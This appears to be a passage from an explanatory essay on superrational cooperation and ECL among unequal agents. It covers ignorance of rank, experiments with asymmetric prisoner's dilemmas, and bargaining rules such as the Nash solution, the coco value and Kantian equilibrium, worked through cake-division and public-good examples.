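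The same reasoning applies to a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. Players have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. People don't seem to follow this argument all the way, at least initially. *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud, 2007) describes an experiment by Selten and Stoecker in which 35 people played 25 series of ten rounds, changing partners between series. Most pairs cooperated at first and defected near the end, but in later series they began defecting earlier and earlier.

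Not knowing one's position can also support cooperation for purely causal reasons. *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty* (Gallice and Monzón 2018) describes a game in which players decide in turn, without knowing their place in the order, whether to pay 1 into a pool, which is then multiplied by some factor and shared equally among them. Players see what their immediate predecessors did and contribute unless they see a defection, so anyone who defects stops everyone after her from contributing.

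Suppose there are ten players, the factor is 2.5, and each player sees the last two choices. A player who contributes gains 1.5. If she defects, she gets 0.25 for every player before her, which is more than 1.5 in the last three positions. If the players knew their positions, contribution would therefore unravel from the end. But a player who has seen two contributions and knows only that she isn't first or second expects 1.375 from defecting, so she contributes. Gallice and Monzón show that full contribution can survive noisy clues about position, although it then requires a larger factor.

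In their game, the late players gain by defecting, because a player's choice affects only those who come after her. On the ladder, the incentive to defect starts at the top, because a player gains only by influencing the person above her. A causal decision theorist could contribute in their game but would defect on the ladder whether or not she knew her position.

Ignorance of rank helps on the ladder because nearly every player who can help somebody also has somebody above her. Suppose instead that one agent has all the power and ninety-nine have none. This inequality removes the ignorance, because any agent who can help others knows that she is the powerful one. Her p is 1, so she has no superrational reason to help, however similar the others are to her. She might still have a reason in ECL, because agents elsewhere may be able to serve her values even if she is the most powerful agent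 in her own world.

### Strong and weak civilizations

Oesterheld applies the ladder to a universe of many civilizations that evolved in similar ways but at different times. Most of them hide, so nobody knows which is the strongest. The leader of one civilization discovers another that still suffers from diseases her own could cure instantly. Her advisers want to destroy it and take its resources. Oesterheld thinks she has good reason to refuse if the civilizations' decisions are correlated strongly enough, because sparing the weaker civilization would give her evidence that stronger ones would spare hers.

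The correlation needed to justify mercy depends on the stakes. Suppose a civilization can take a weaker one's resources, which are worth 1 to her, and being spared by a stronger civilization would be worth 20. Suppose also that her choosing mercy raises the probability that a stronger civilization would spare her by 0.3. She should then show mercy if the chance of ever meeting a stronger civilization is above 1/6. If the increase is below 0.05, she does better by taking the resources, even if such a meeting is certain.

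Her discovery is also evidence about her own rank. If there are a hundred civilizations and she has no idea where hers ranks, the chance that it is the strongest is 1%. After one random encounter with a weaker civilization, the chance rises to 2%. After 49 encounters, all with weaker ones, it is 50%. A single such encounter therefore hardly affects her reason for mercy, but a long run of them could eliminate it.

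Oesterheld suggests that civilizations might hide partly to keep everyone ignorant of who would win a war. One civilization's decision to hide is evidence that others hide too. If they all advertised their strength, the strongest would know that it had nothing to fear, and it would have no reason to be merciful unless it had committed to mercy earlier or was updateless. The second strongest could then expect no mercy from the only stronger civilization, so it would have no reason to be merciful either.

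The example leaves open how much influence a civilization has over much more advanced ones. The leader needs influence over civilizations that could destroy hers, not over the one she has found, which can't. Those civilizations may be thousands of years ahead of hers and may have considered arguments she has never heard of. Their similar evolution is some reason to expect them to think like her, but the difference in civilizational maturity, which Gloor lists as an asymmetry, is a reason to doubt it.

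### The millionaire and the beggar

Agents who can help each other may have very unequal resources. Oesterheld imagines a compromise between a millionaire and a beggar who want different things. If they give both sets of preferences equal weight, the millionaire devotes half of her resources to the beggar's preferences and receives little in return, so she is better off without the compromise.

Suppose a richer agent has $1,000,000 and a poorer agent has $100, their decisions are perfectly correlated, and each can do 50% more per dollar for the other's aims than for its own. If each spends half its money on the other's aims, the richer agent's aims get the equivalent of $500,075 and the poorer agent's get $750,050. The richer agent would have done almost twice as well by spending everything on its own aims. The poorer agent can offer at most its whole $100, which is worth $150 to the richer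 agent. In that case, the richer agent gains only if it spends less than $150 on the poorer agent's aims, and the poorer agent gains only if the richer one spends more than $66.67. Even perfect correlation can't make this a large deal, because the poorer agent has so little to offer.

Oesterheld suggests that the gains from a compromise should probably be proportional to the resources each value system invests in it. In this example, each person would then spend $100 on the other's aims and gain $50. If the gains were instead proportional to what they own, she would spend about $66.67 on his aims and gain about $83, while he would gain less than a cent.

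He favours proportional gains because people with common or powerful values also need an incentive to take part. If every value system gained the same amount, one with a thousand adherents would get no more than one with a single adherent. Someone who knew that another adherent of her values had already joined might gain nothing by joining herself. This worry is weaker if the adherents decide alike and don't yet know what the others have done, because none of them can expect the rest to join while she stays out.

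Equal weights are more attractive to someone who doesn't yet know whether she will be the millionaire or the beggar. With an even chance of each, she expects $500,050 without a deal and about $625,000 if both agents give half. She should commit to giving half if r is above 2/3. But people generally know whether they are rich before they hear of superrationality, so this argument can persuade a millionaire only if she is updateless.

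As on the ladder, the millionaire might have a reason to help beggars if richer people could help her. She may prefer a rule by which millionaires help only one another. Oesterheld's warning about narrow rules applies here, because if she chooses this rule, her choice is evidence that billionaires will exclude her. How much this should worry her depends on who holds the resources that could serve her aims. If other millionaires hold most of them, she loses little by excluding beggars. The warning also matters less for agents nearer the top.

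Inequality limits cooperation in repeated games too. According to *Social dilemmas among unequals*, players who contribute to a common pool can't sustain full cooperation if one of them has most of the resources. For a player to keep cooperating, the future help she can expect from the others must be worth more than what she would save by defecting now.

Suppose two players pay into a pool that is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so each gets 80 cents for every dollar that either pays in. Even if they are almost certain to play again, the richer player has reason to contribute everything only if she has no more than four times as much as the other. The same condition applies to superrational players in a single round, except that the chance of another round is replaced by r, which measures how strongly her choice is evidence about the other player's. If r is 0.5, the richer player can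 have at most twice as much. If she has more than that, she has a reason to contribute only if her choice is also evidence about third parties who can help her.

### Experiments with unequal payoffs

Experiments on asymmetric prisoner's dilemmas involve milder inequality, in which both players can still help each other. Beckenkamp and colleagues had 54 students at the University of Bonn play 40 rounds with the same partner. Nine pairs played a game with high payoffs for both players, nine played one with low payoffs for both, and nine played an unequal game in which one player had the high payoffs and the other had the low ones. Everyone knew both players' payoffs. In all three games, a player who cooperated while the other defected got nothing.

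| Game | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low payoffs | 8 each | 4 each | 12 | 70% |
| High payoffs | 12 each | 6 each | 18 | 59% |
| Unequal payoffs | 12 and 8 | 6 and 4 | 18 or 12 | 39% |

In all these games, cooperating costs a player half as much as she gains from the other's cooperation. A player who cares only about her own money should therefore cooperate in a single round of any of them if r is above 0.5. Yet people cooperated much less in the unequal game. The evidence is fairly weak because there were so few pairs. The difference from the two equal games together was statistically significant, but the difference from the high-payoff game alone was not.

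Pairs in the unequal game were also less likely to keep cooperating. Only one of the nine cooperated for more than twenty rounds in a row, compared with eleven of the eighteen pairs in the equal games. Players with the lower payoffs broke off mutual cooperation by defecting alone nine times, and those with the higher payoffs did so twice.

A pair could have equalized their earnings at 9 a round if the better-paid player had always cooperated and the other had defected every fourth round. No pair did this. One pair took turns defecting for the last twenty rounds, which gave them averages of 9 and 6, less than the 12 and 8 they would have earned by cooperating throughout. In an earlier experiment by Murnighan and King that Beckenkamp and colleagues review, cooperation in asymmetric games was rare when players couldn't communicate, and superrational agents can't communicate either.

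Beckenkamp and colleagues think the two kinds of player had different ideas of a fair outcome. The worse-paid player may feel entitled to defect occasionally to make up for the unequal payoffs, while the better-paid player sees steady cooperation as the obvious arrangement. If so, each player's bias depends on her position, and this kind of bias weakens correlation most.

Of the other comparisons in their review, Croson's 1999 experiment is the closest to a one-shot game, because her 80 participants changed partners between games. She added 10 to all of one player's payoffs and subtracted 10 from all of the other's, which left each player's gain from defecting unchanged. Cooperation still fell from 77.5% to 62.5%, with no significant difference between the two roles. Sheposh and Gallo tripled one player's payoffs in a 50-round game, and cooperation fell from 39% to 31%. The worse-paid players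 cooperated 25% of the time and the better-paid 37%. Schellenberg doubled one player's payoffs. Against partners who followed a preset pattern of moves, people cooperated more in the better-paid role than in an equal game, and less in the worse-paid role. When the participants played each other, he found no significant difference between equal and unequal games.

In a study by Talley, full information about the other player's payoffs increased cooperation in equal games but reduced it in unequal ones. So cooperation fell partly because players knew about the inequality, as it does on the ladder, though Talley's players were comparing payoffs rather than working out who could influence whom.

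Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric payoffs in simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma games*, also found less cooperation with unequal payoffs when both players chose at the same time. When one player chose first, people cooperated most if the worse-paid player went first. But a second player who has seen the first move can reward or punish it, which doesn't require the players to be similar.

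Reward and punishment also make the Bonn results unusable as a test of superrationality, because a causal decision theorist has plenty of reason to cooperate over 40 rounds with one partner. Croson's design mostly removes that reason, but her participants could have cooperated out of kindness. All the players in these experiments could help or hurt their partners, so the results aren't evidence about agents in the beggar's position.

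The experiments suggest that people treat unequal payoffs as a relevant difference even when their own incentives stay the same. A superrational player paired with such a person should therefore expect to have less influence in an unequal game than in an equal one, although the threshold she must meet is no lower.

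## Choosing a common plan when the players are not alike

When players have unequal stakes or resources, they have to settle whether to cooperate and what each should do. In Hofstadter's game, the rule "do what is best if everyone does it" settles both questions, because there are only two choices that everyone could make together, and everyone prefers the same one. In an unequal game, many plans may help everyone, and the players may disagree about which is best. This problem remains even if they reason identically and know that they do.

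### Superrational cake cutting

Oesterheld illustrates the problem with three players who own cakes. Player 1 has one strawberry cake and one vanilla cake, player 2 has three vanilla cakes, and player 3 has one strawberry cake. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes both flavors equally. They all know this, and their decisions are strongly correlated. They can send each other any fraction of their cakes, but they can't communicate, and each must send her cake before she receives any.

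If a cake of a player's less favoured flavour is worth 1 to her, the players start with utilities of 3, 3 and 1. Suppose player 2 sends one vanilla cake to player 1 and two to player 3, while player 3 sends her strawberry cake to player 2. Their utilities become 5, 4 and 2, so everyone gains.

Infinitely many other divisions also help everyone. Under this one, player 1 gains 2 without sending anything, so the other two might prefer to leave her out. If player 2 sent 2.5 vanilla cakes to player 3 for the strawberry cake, they would get 4.5 and 2.5. The plan could also be improved without making player 2 worse off. If players 1 and 3 swapped a strawberry cake for three quarters of a vanilla one after carrying it out, they would get 5.5 and 2.25.

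Oesterheld points out that the players can't easily tell what their choices are evidence of. If player 1 sends player 2 some strawberry cake, she may expect vanilla cake from player 2, but she can't tell from the set-up how much. But Oesterheld regards symmetry as a matter of degree. If one player in a donation game gained slightly more than the others, it would probably still be obvious what to do.

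### Doing the same thing in an unequal game

Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, formalize Hofstadter's rule. They call an action superrationally justifiable if, when everyone chooses it, no player would do better if everyone chose some other single action instead. The definition requires the players to have the same actions available, so it doesn't cover the cake problem, in which player 2 has no strawberry cake to send.

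Players with the same actions may still have no justifiable one. In a game known as the Battle of the Sexes, two people each choose between a boxing match and a ballet. They get 2 and 1 if both choose boxing, 1 and 2 if both choose ballet, and nothing if they choose differently. It doesn't help them to choose boxing with some shared probability, because the first player wants that probability to be 1 and the second wants it to be 0. (Tohmé and Viglizzo give the best probabilities as 1/3 and 2/3, which are actually the worst for the two players, but they are right that there is no solution.)

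Some unequal games do seem to have an obvious answer. Here is a prisoner's dilemma in which the first player has more to gain:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so cooperating is justifiable. But this depends on how the actions are named. If we swapped the names of the second player's two actions, the players would be choosing between an outcome that gives the first player 0 and the second 3, and one that gives the first player 5 and the second 0. They would disagree about which is better. In a symmetric game, swapping the players leaves the payoffs unchanged, which shows which of their actions correspond. Tohmé and Viglizzo therefore limit their theory to symmetric games, where they prove that a justifiable action always exists.

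They then ask what players must believe to choose it. A player has a superrational type if she is certain that the others have the same type and that they will all choose the same justifiable action. If only one action is justifiable, and all the players have superrational types and act on them, they will all choose it. In a later version, the players' types can come from different sets if the types correspond in a suitable way, but the players must still have the same actions.

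Even in a symmetric game, the theory can leave a choice open. Suppose two players each pick a, b or c. They get 3 each if both pick a or both pick b, 2 each if both pick c, and nothing otherwise. Both a and b are justifiable, so two players with superrational types can fail to match. If each is equally likely to pick a or b, their expected payoff is 1.5 each. They would do better if both picked c, which pays less than matching on a or b but is the only option with its payoff, so they can't confuse it with another.

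*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends superrationality to asymmetric games. It relies on counterfactuals, claims about what the other player would have done if one had chosen differently, and assumes that the games have no ties. Agents who are merely similar don't predict each other perfectly, so they still need a way to work out which of their actions correspond.

### One sum for everyone to maximise

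Oesterheld proposes that the players first choose a compromise utility function, and that each then does her part in whatever plan maximises it. He imposes one condition on this function. If every player likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise must rank it at least as highly too. According to a theorem that he takes from Resnik and Fishburn, any compromise that satisfies this condition and ranks gambles by expected utility is equivalent to a weighted sum of the players' utility functions, with no negative weights. The theorem is a version of one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. (Harsanyi's proof contained an error, but others have since found correct proofs.)

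The theorem does not determine which weights to use. A player who gives all the weight to her own utility function also satisfies the condition, since she never rejects a gamble that everyone, including her, likes at least as much as the alternative.

A shared sum is easiest to maximise when utilities add up across separate places. The sum then splits into one part for each player, which depends only on what that player does, so she can maximise her part without knowing what the others are doing. Oesterheld thinks this is a natural assumption for agents too far apart to interfere with one another. The assumption fails for someone who wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere in the universe. A second proof is worth nothing to her, so the value of working on one depends on whether somebody else has already found one.

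In an example from Treutlein, both players gain by maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's values is worth 1 to her. Spending on Bob's values has diminishing returns, and he gets √(2x) from each player who spends x units on them. If both are selfish, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If both instead give Bob's utility a weight of 1.92 and Alice's a weight of 1, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's. She then gets about 11.3 and he gets about 3.84. Although both follow the same rule, Alice gives away less than a fifth of her resources and Bob gives away well over half of his.

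The sum works much less well with cake, because there are no diminishing returns. Each flavor goes entirely to the player with the highest weighted value for it, so at least one of the three players gets nothing unless there is a tie. If all the weights are 1, player 2 gets both strawberry cakes, player 1 gets all four vanilla cakes, and player 3 loses the cake she had. Raising player 3's weight to more than 2 but less than 4 gives her all the vanilla cake and leaves player 1 with nothing.

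Ties allow everyone to gain but don't guarantee it. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 2, a strawberry cake adds the same amount to the weighted sum whether player 2 or player 3 gets it, and a vanilla cake adds the same amount whether player 1 or player 3 gets it. Many divisions that help everyone then maximise the sum, but so does giving all six cakes to player 3.

Oesterheld suspects that suitable weights exist when a small change in the weights only slightly changes what each player expects to gain. This condition holds for Alice and Bob but not for the cake players. Agents who face many different opportunities are probably more like Alice and Bob, because a small change in the weights would redirect only a few of their efforts.

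### Setting the weights

Before the players can meaningfully give everyone equal weight, they must choose a scale for each utility function, a step known as normalisation. Multiplying a player's utility function by 100 doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it makes her utility count a hundred times as much in the sum.

Range normalisation sets each player's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 1. The cake players could get at most 10, 12 and 6, so range normalisation divides their utilities by those numbers. Player 3 still gets nothing. Oesterheld objects that the method can give people no reason to take part, as when a millionaire has to share equally with a beggar, and that this can happen even to agents with equal resources. Suppose one agent cares mostly about a state that is almost never attainable, so ordinary decisions move his normalised utility by 0.01. Another agent divides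 all outcomes into good and bad, and ordinary decisions move hers by 0.5. She will win nearly every time they conflict, so he has little reason to take part.

Variance normalisation instead scales the utility functions so that they have equal variance across the possible outcomes. Treutlein reports that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defend it as a voting method. Under strong assumptions about the voters' ignorance, it makes everyone equally likely to change the result. Gloor supports it in his post for the Center on Long-Term Risk because it gives more weight to values that are hard to serve. If decisions usually change one agent's utility by about 1 and another's by about 10, a rare chance to give the first agent 2 counts as much as a chance to give the second 20.

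Treutlein objects that someone can still lose under variance normalisation. In his example, the first player can give up 1 unit so that the second gains 3, but the second can do nothing useful for the first. Their utilities have the same variance if all outcomes are equally likely, so maximising the normalised sum requires the first player to make the sacrifice. She then has no reason to join. Player 3 in the cake problem also still ends up with nothing if each cake is equally likely to go to any of the players.

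Oesterheld suggests choosing the weights so that everyone expects the same gain from the compromise. He admits that this isn't yet precise, because a player's gain could be measured against a world with no compromise, against what she should expect if she defects, or against a compromise among everyone else. Equalizing gains also requires a common unit of utility. But a mistake about units does less damage here than in an unweighted sum, because it changes only how much each player gains and leaves nobody worse off.

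In the table, equal gains are measured in the units used above. The last row anticipates the Nash bargaining solution.

| Plan for the cakes | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps her own | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| The redistribution described first | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Equal weights, range or variance normalisation | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Equal gains | 4.57 | 4.57 | 2.57 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 4.83 | 6.67 | 1.92 |

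### The Nash bargaining solution

Treutlein thinks players should choose an outcome directly and work out the weights afterwards, if they need them. He favours the Nash bargaining solution, which is the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains over what each would get without a deal. For the cake players, the gains are about 1.83, 3.67 and 0.92. No pair of players could both do better by leaving out the third.

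The Nash solution does not depend on the choice of units. If we doubled all of player 2's utilities, the product of the gains would double for every plan, so the same plan would still have the largest product. With equal gains, the same change would reduce player 2's share from 4.57 to 3.85 in the original units. The Nash solution does still equalise gains, but in units that come from the problem itself. It maximises the weighted sum with weights of 1, 1/2 and 2, and each player's gain multiplied by its weight is 1.83.

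Treutlein's case for the Nash bargaining solution rests partly on axioms. Nobody should end up worse off than without a deal, and the players should leave no gains unused. The outcome shouldn't depend on the units of each player's utility or on how the players are numbered. Many solutions meet these conditions. Lensberg showed in 1988 that adding one more condition leaves only the Nash solution. If some players' shares are fixed and the others renegotiate, the others must reach the same division as before. Models of actual bargaining also support the Nash solution. If two people take turns making offers, and the talks might collapse after each offer, the result approaches the Nash solution as the risk of collapse approaches zero.

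The main alternative to the Nash solution is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives every player the same fraction of the largest gain she could get. Treutlein thinks it gives the wrong result when agents share values. Suppose two players have the same values, a third has different ones, and they have a surplus to divide between the two sets of values. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to each set, as though there were only two players, whereas the Nash solution gives two thirds to the set that two players hold.

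The Nash solution needs a baseline, the outcome if there is no deal, but it is unclear what that would be in ECL, where nobody makes an offer that anyone could refuse. One natural baseline is the outcome when everyone pursues their own values. Another is the outcome when players carry out threats chosen to improve their bargaining positions. Treutlein gives a game in which selfish play gives each player 3, but one of them can reduce the other's payoff to −3 by giving up only 1 of her own. If this threat is the baseline, the Nash solution gives the player who makes it 4.75 and her victim 2.5, which is less than he would get from selfish play. Treutlein doubts that threats should matter in ECL but regards the choice of baseline as an open problem.

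The other difficulty is that some players may prefer a deal that includes fewer players. In another of his examples, three players each get 3 without cooperating. The first two could get 5 each by trading only with each other. The Nash solution for all three gives the first two about 4.33 each and gives 5.67 to the third, who can do little for either of them. The first two would therefore do better by leaving her out.

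Treutlein proves that if contributions are additive, there is always a plan that no group could leave and make all its members better off. The proof assumes that a group that leaves expects the others to respond with whichever efficient bargain is worst for that group. If the group expects the others just to pursue their own values, there may be no stable plan. In one of his games, selfish play gives three players 5, 5 and 15. The first two could get 8 each by cooperating with each other, which would leave the third with 5. No plan is stable because the first two won't accept less than 8 each, the third won't accept less than 15, and no plan gives all three that much.

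### Side payments and the coco value

Players who can pay each other can divide the gains more simply. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai split any two-player game into a part where the players' interests coincide and a part where they conflict. In the first part, both players get the average of their two payoffs. In the second, each gets half the difference between her own payoff and the other's, so whatever one wins the other loses. A player's coco value (short for "cooperative-competitive") is the highest payoff available in the first part plus the most she can guarantee herself in the second.

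In the unequal prisoner's dilemma above, the average payoff is highest when both cooperate, at (4 + 2) / 2 = 3. In the competitive part, the first player's results are:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 1 | −1.5 |
| First defects | 2.5 | 0 |

In the competitive part, the first player can guarantee herself 0 by defecting, and the second can hold her to 0 by defecting too. So each player's coco value is 3 + 0 = 3. They get these values if both cooperate, for payoffs of 4 and 2, and the first pays the second 1. They never play the competitive part, but it affects the size of the payment. If mutual defection gave them 1.5 and 0.5, the first player could guarantee herself 0.5 in that part. The coco values would then be 3.5 and 2.5, and the payment would fall to 0.5.

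*Periodic Strategies II* (2020) accordingly defines the solution as a pair of strategies together with a side payment, which can go in either direction. Without payments, the players may be unable to achieve the values. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) gives the example of the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to continue or quit, and no sequence of moves produces the coco value without a payment. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the idea, including the payments, to games with many players.

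ECL partners can't send each other money, and they may have no common unit of utility. Even where payments are possible, the coco value doesn't always make superrational cooperation easier. Suppose both players of the unequal dilemma have the same evidential influence, r, over each other, and the first player's cooperative plan includes the coco value's payment of 1 to the second. Without the payment, the first gives up 1 for a possible benefit of 4, so she needs r above 0.25. The second gives up 1 for a possible 2 and needs r above 0.5. With the payment, the first gives up 2 for 4 and the second gives up 1 for 3, so their thresholds are 0.5 and 0.33. Either way, they both cooperate only if r is above 0.5. A payment of about 0.56 would lower the requirement to about 0.39, although the first player would keep the larger share.

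### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer offers a rule for players who can vary how much they contribute. Suppose two people put effort into a public good. Each unit of effort, whoever provides it, adds 1 to the first person's utility and 4 to the second's, and each person loses utility equal to half the square of her own effort. If both are selfish, they choose efforts of 1 and 4, which give them utilities of 4.5 and 12.

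Each person might ask what level of effort would be best for them if both chose it. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016) calls this simple Kantian optimization. The first person's answer is 2 and the second's is 8, so the rule doesn't give them a common plan.

Roemer's rule compares proportional changes instead. Each person asks whether she would gain if everyone multiplied their effort by the same factor. As *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (2026) defines it, a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium is a set of efforts at which nobody would gain from any such factor. If the efforts are e₁ and e₂, this requires

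e₁ + e₂ = e₁² and 4(e₁ + e₂) = e₂²

The solution is 3 and 6. Neither person could then do better without making the other worse off, so the rule gives an efficient plan in which people who differ do different things. A superrational agent could follow the rule if her decision to scale her effort up or down were evidence that the other would scale his by the same factor.

However, the efforts of 3 and 6 give utilities of 4.5 and 18, so the second person gains 6 and the first gains nothing. If the first person follows the rule while the second stays at his selfish effort of 4, she will choose an effort of about 2.56, and her utility will fall to 3.28 while his rises to 18.25. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026) describes this vulnerability to free riders as a challenge for the whole approach.

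The result depends on the point from which people measure their contributions. Roemer's rule scales each person's total effort. Suppose the two people instead scale only the effort they add to their selfish levels of 1 and 4. Their efforts are then about 2.59 and 6.52, and their utilities are 5.76 and 15.17, so both gain. In this example, the outcome is exactly the Nash bargaining solution with selfish play as the baseline. But the instruction to scale one's effort doesn't specify a starting point, and the second person does better when they start from zero.

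Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality*, find that unequal people may also disagree about what to scale. In their model, two people with different amounts of money, say 10 and 14, divide it between private consumption and a public good. Each wants to maximize the product of her own consumption and the public good.

| Rule | Contributions | Poorer person's product | Richer person's product |
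|---|---|---|---|
| Each is selfish | 2 and 6 | 64 | 64 |
| Scale contributions | 5 and 7 | 60 | 84 |
| Scale consumption, with equal consumption | 4 and 8 | 72 | 72 |

If they scale contributions, each gives half of what she has, and the poorer person does worse than if both were selfish. Sloev and Lianos show that this happens whenever the richer person has more than 5/4 times as much as the poorer. If they scale consumption, the rule requires only that they consume 12 between them. Any division of the 12, equal or not, satisfies the rule, so they would still have to agree on one.

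A gift beforehand could persuade the poorer person to accept the first rule. If the richer person gave her 1, they would have 11 and 13, and scaling contributions would then produce 66 and 78, leaving both better off than in the selfish outcome. Sloev and Lianos assume that people can bind themselves to the rule they choose, so these obstacles arise even when nobody can cheat. *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* shows that different efficient outcomes can all be Kantian equilibria under suitable rules, which widens the choice further.

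### Whether unlike agents would choose the same plan

Agents who can't communicate need a Schelling point, a choice that stands out enough for each to expect the others to make it. Treutlein argues that the Nash solution could be one, because it follows from simple axioms that agents anywhere might find plausible, and because maximising a product of gains is an easy idea to discover. He adds that searches for it turn up more than ten times as many papers as searches for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, though he concedes that this may be because Nash published first and is more famous. The count is some evidence of which solution other humans would choose, but very little evidence of what aliens would choose. Treutlein lists as an open question whether one can rigorously justify the inference "if I choose the Nash bargaining solution, others probably will too".

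The proposals favour different players. In the cake problem, players 1 and 2 do better under the Nash solution and player 3 does better with equal gains. In the public-good game, one person wants to scale efforts from zero and the other from the selfish levels. So an agent's choice of solution is evidence about what agents in other positions will choose only if she would make the same choice in their place, perhaps because the solution is simple.

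Disagreement about the solution needn't be disastrous. Suppose player 2 sends the vanilla cake that the Nash solution requires, player 3 sends the strawberry cake that equalizing gains requires, and player 1 sends her strawberry cake to player 2, as both plans allow. They end up with 4.83, 4.57 and 2.44, so they all still gain.

Disagreement about how to carry out a division can do more harm. Suppose all three players choose equal gains. They can reach the same final shares by two routes. In the first, player 1 sends her whole strawberry cake to player 2, and player 3 adds a seventh of hers. In the second, player 3 sends her whole strawberry cake to player 2, while player 1 sends a seventh of hers to player 2 and the rest to player 3. If player 1 uses the second route and player 3 uses the first, player 2 receives only two sevenths of a strawberry cake, and her utility falls from 3 to 1.14.

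Treutlein has a similar example, but he expects such cases to be rare because they require players to face exactly the same fixed exchange rate between one another's utilities. When returns diminish, as they do for Bob, each efficient outcome usually determines exactly what every player does. Nobody has worked out how much agents would lose in general if they chose different solutions, or used the same solution with different estimates.

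Oesterheld hopes that people can manage without a formula. He observes that most people have never studied game theory, yet their sense of fairness seems to suffice in most negotiations. But negotiators can talk to each other, and people seem to do worse when they can't. In the Bonn experiment with unequal payoffs, no pair found the pattern of play that would have equalized their earnings.
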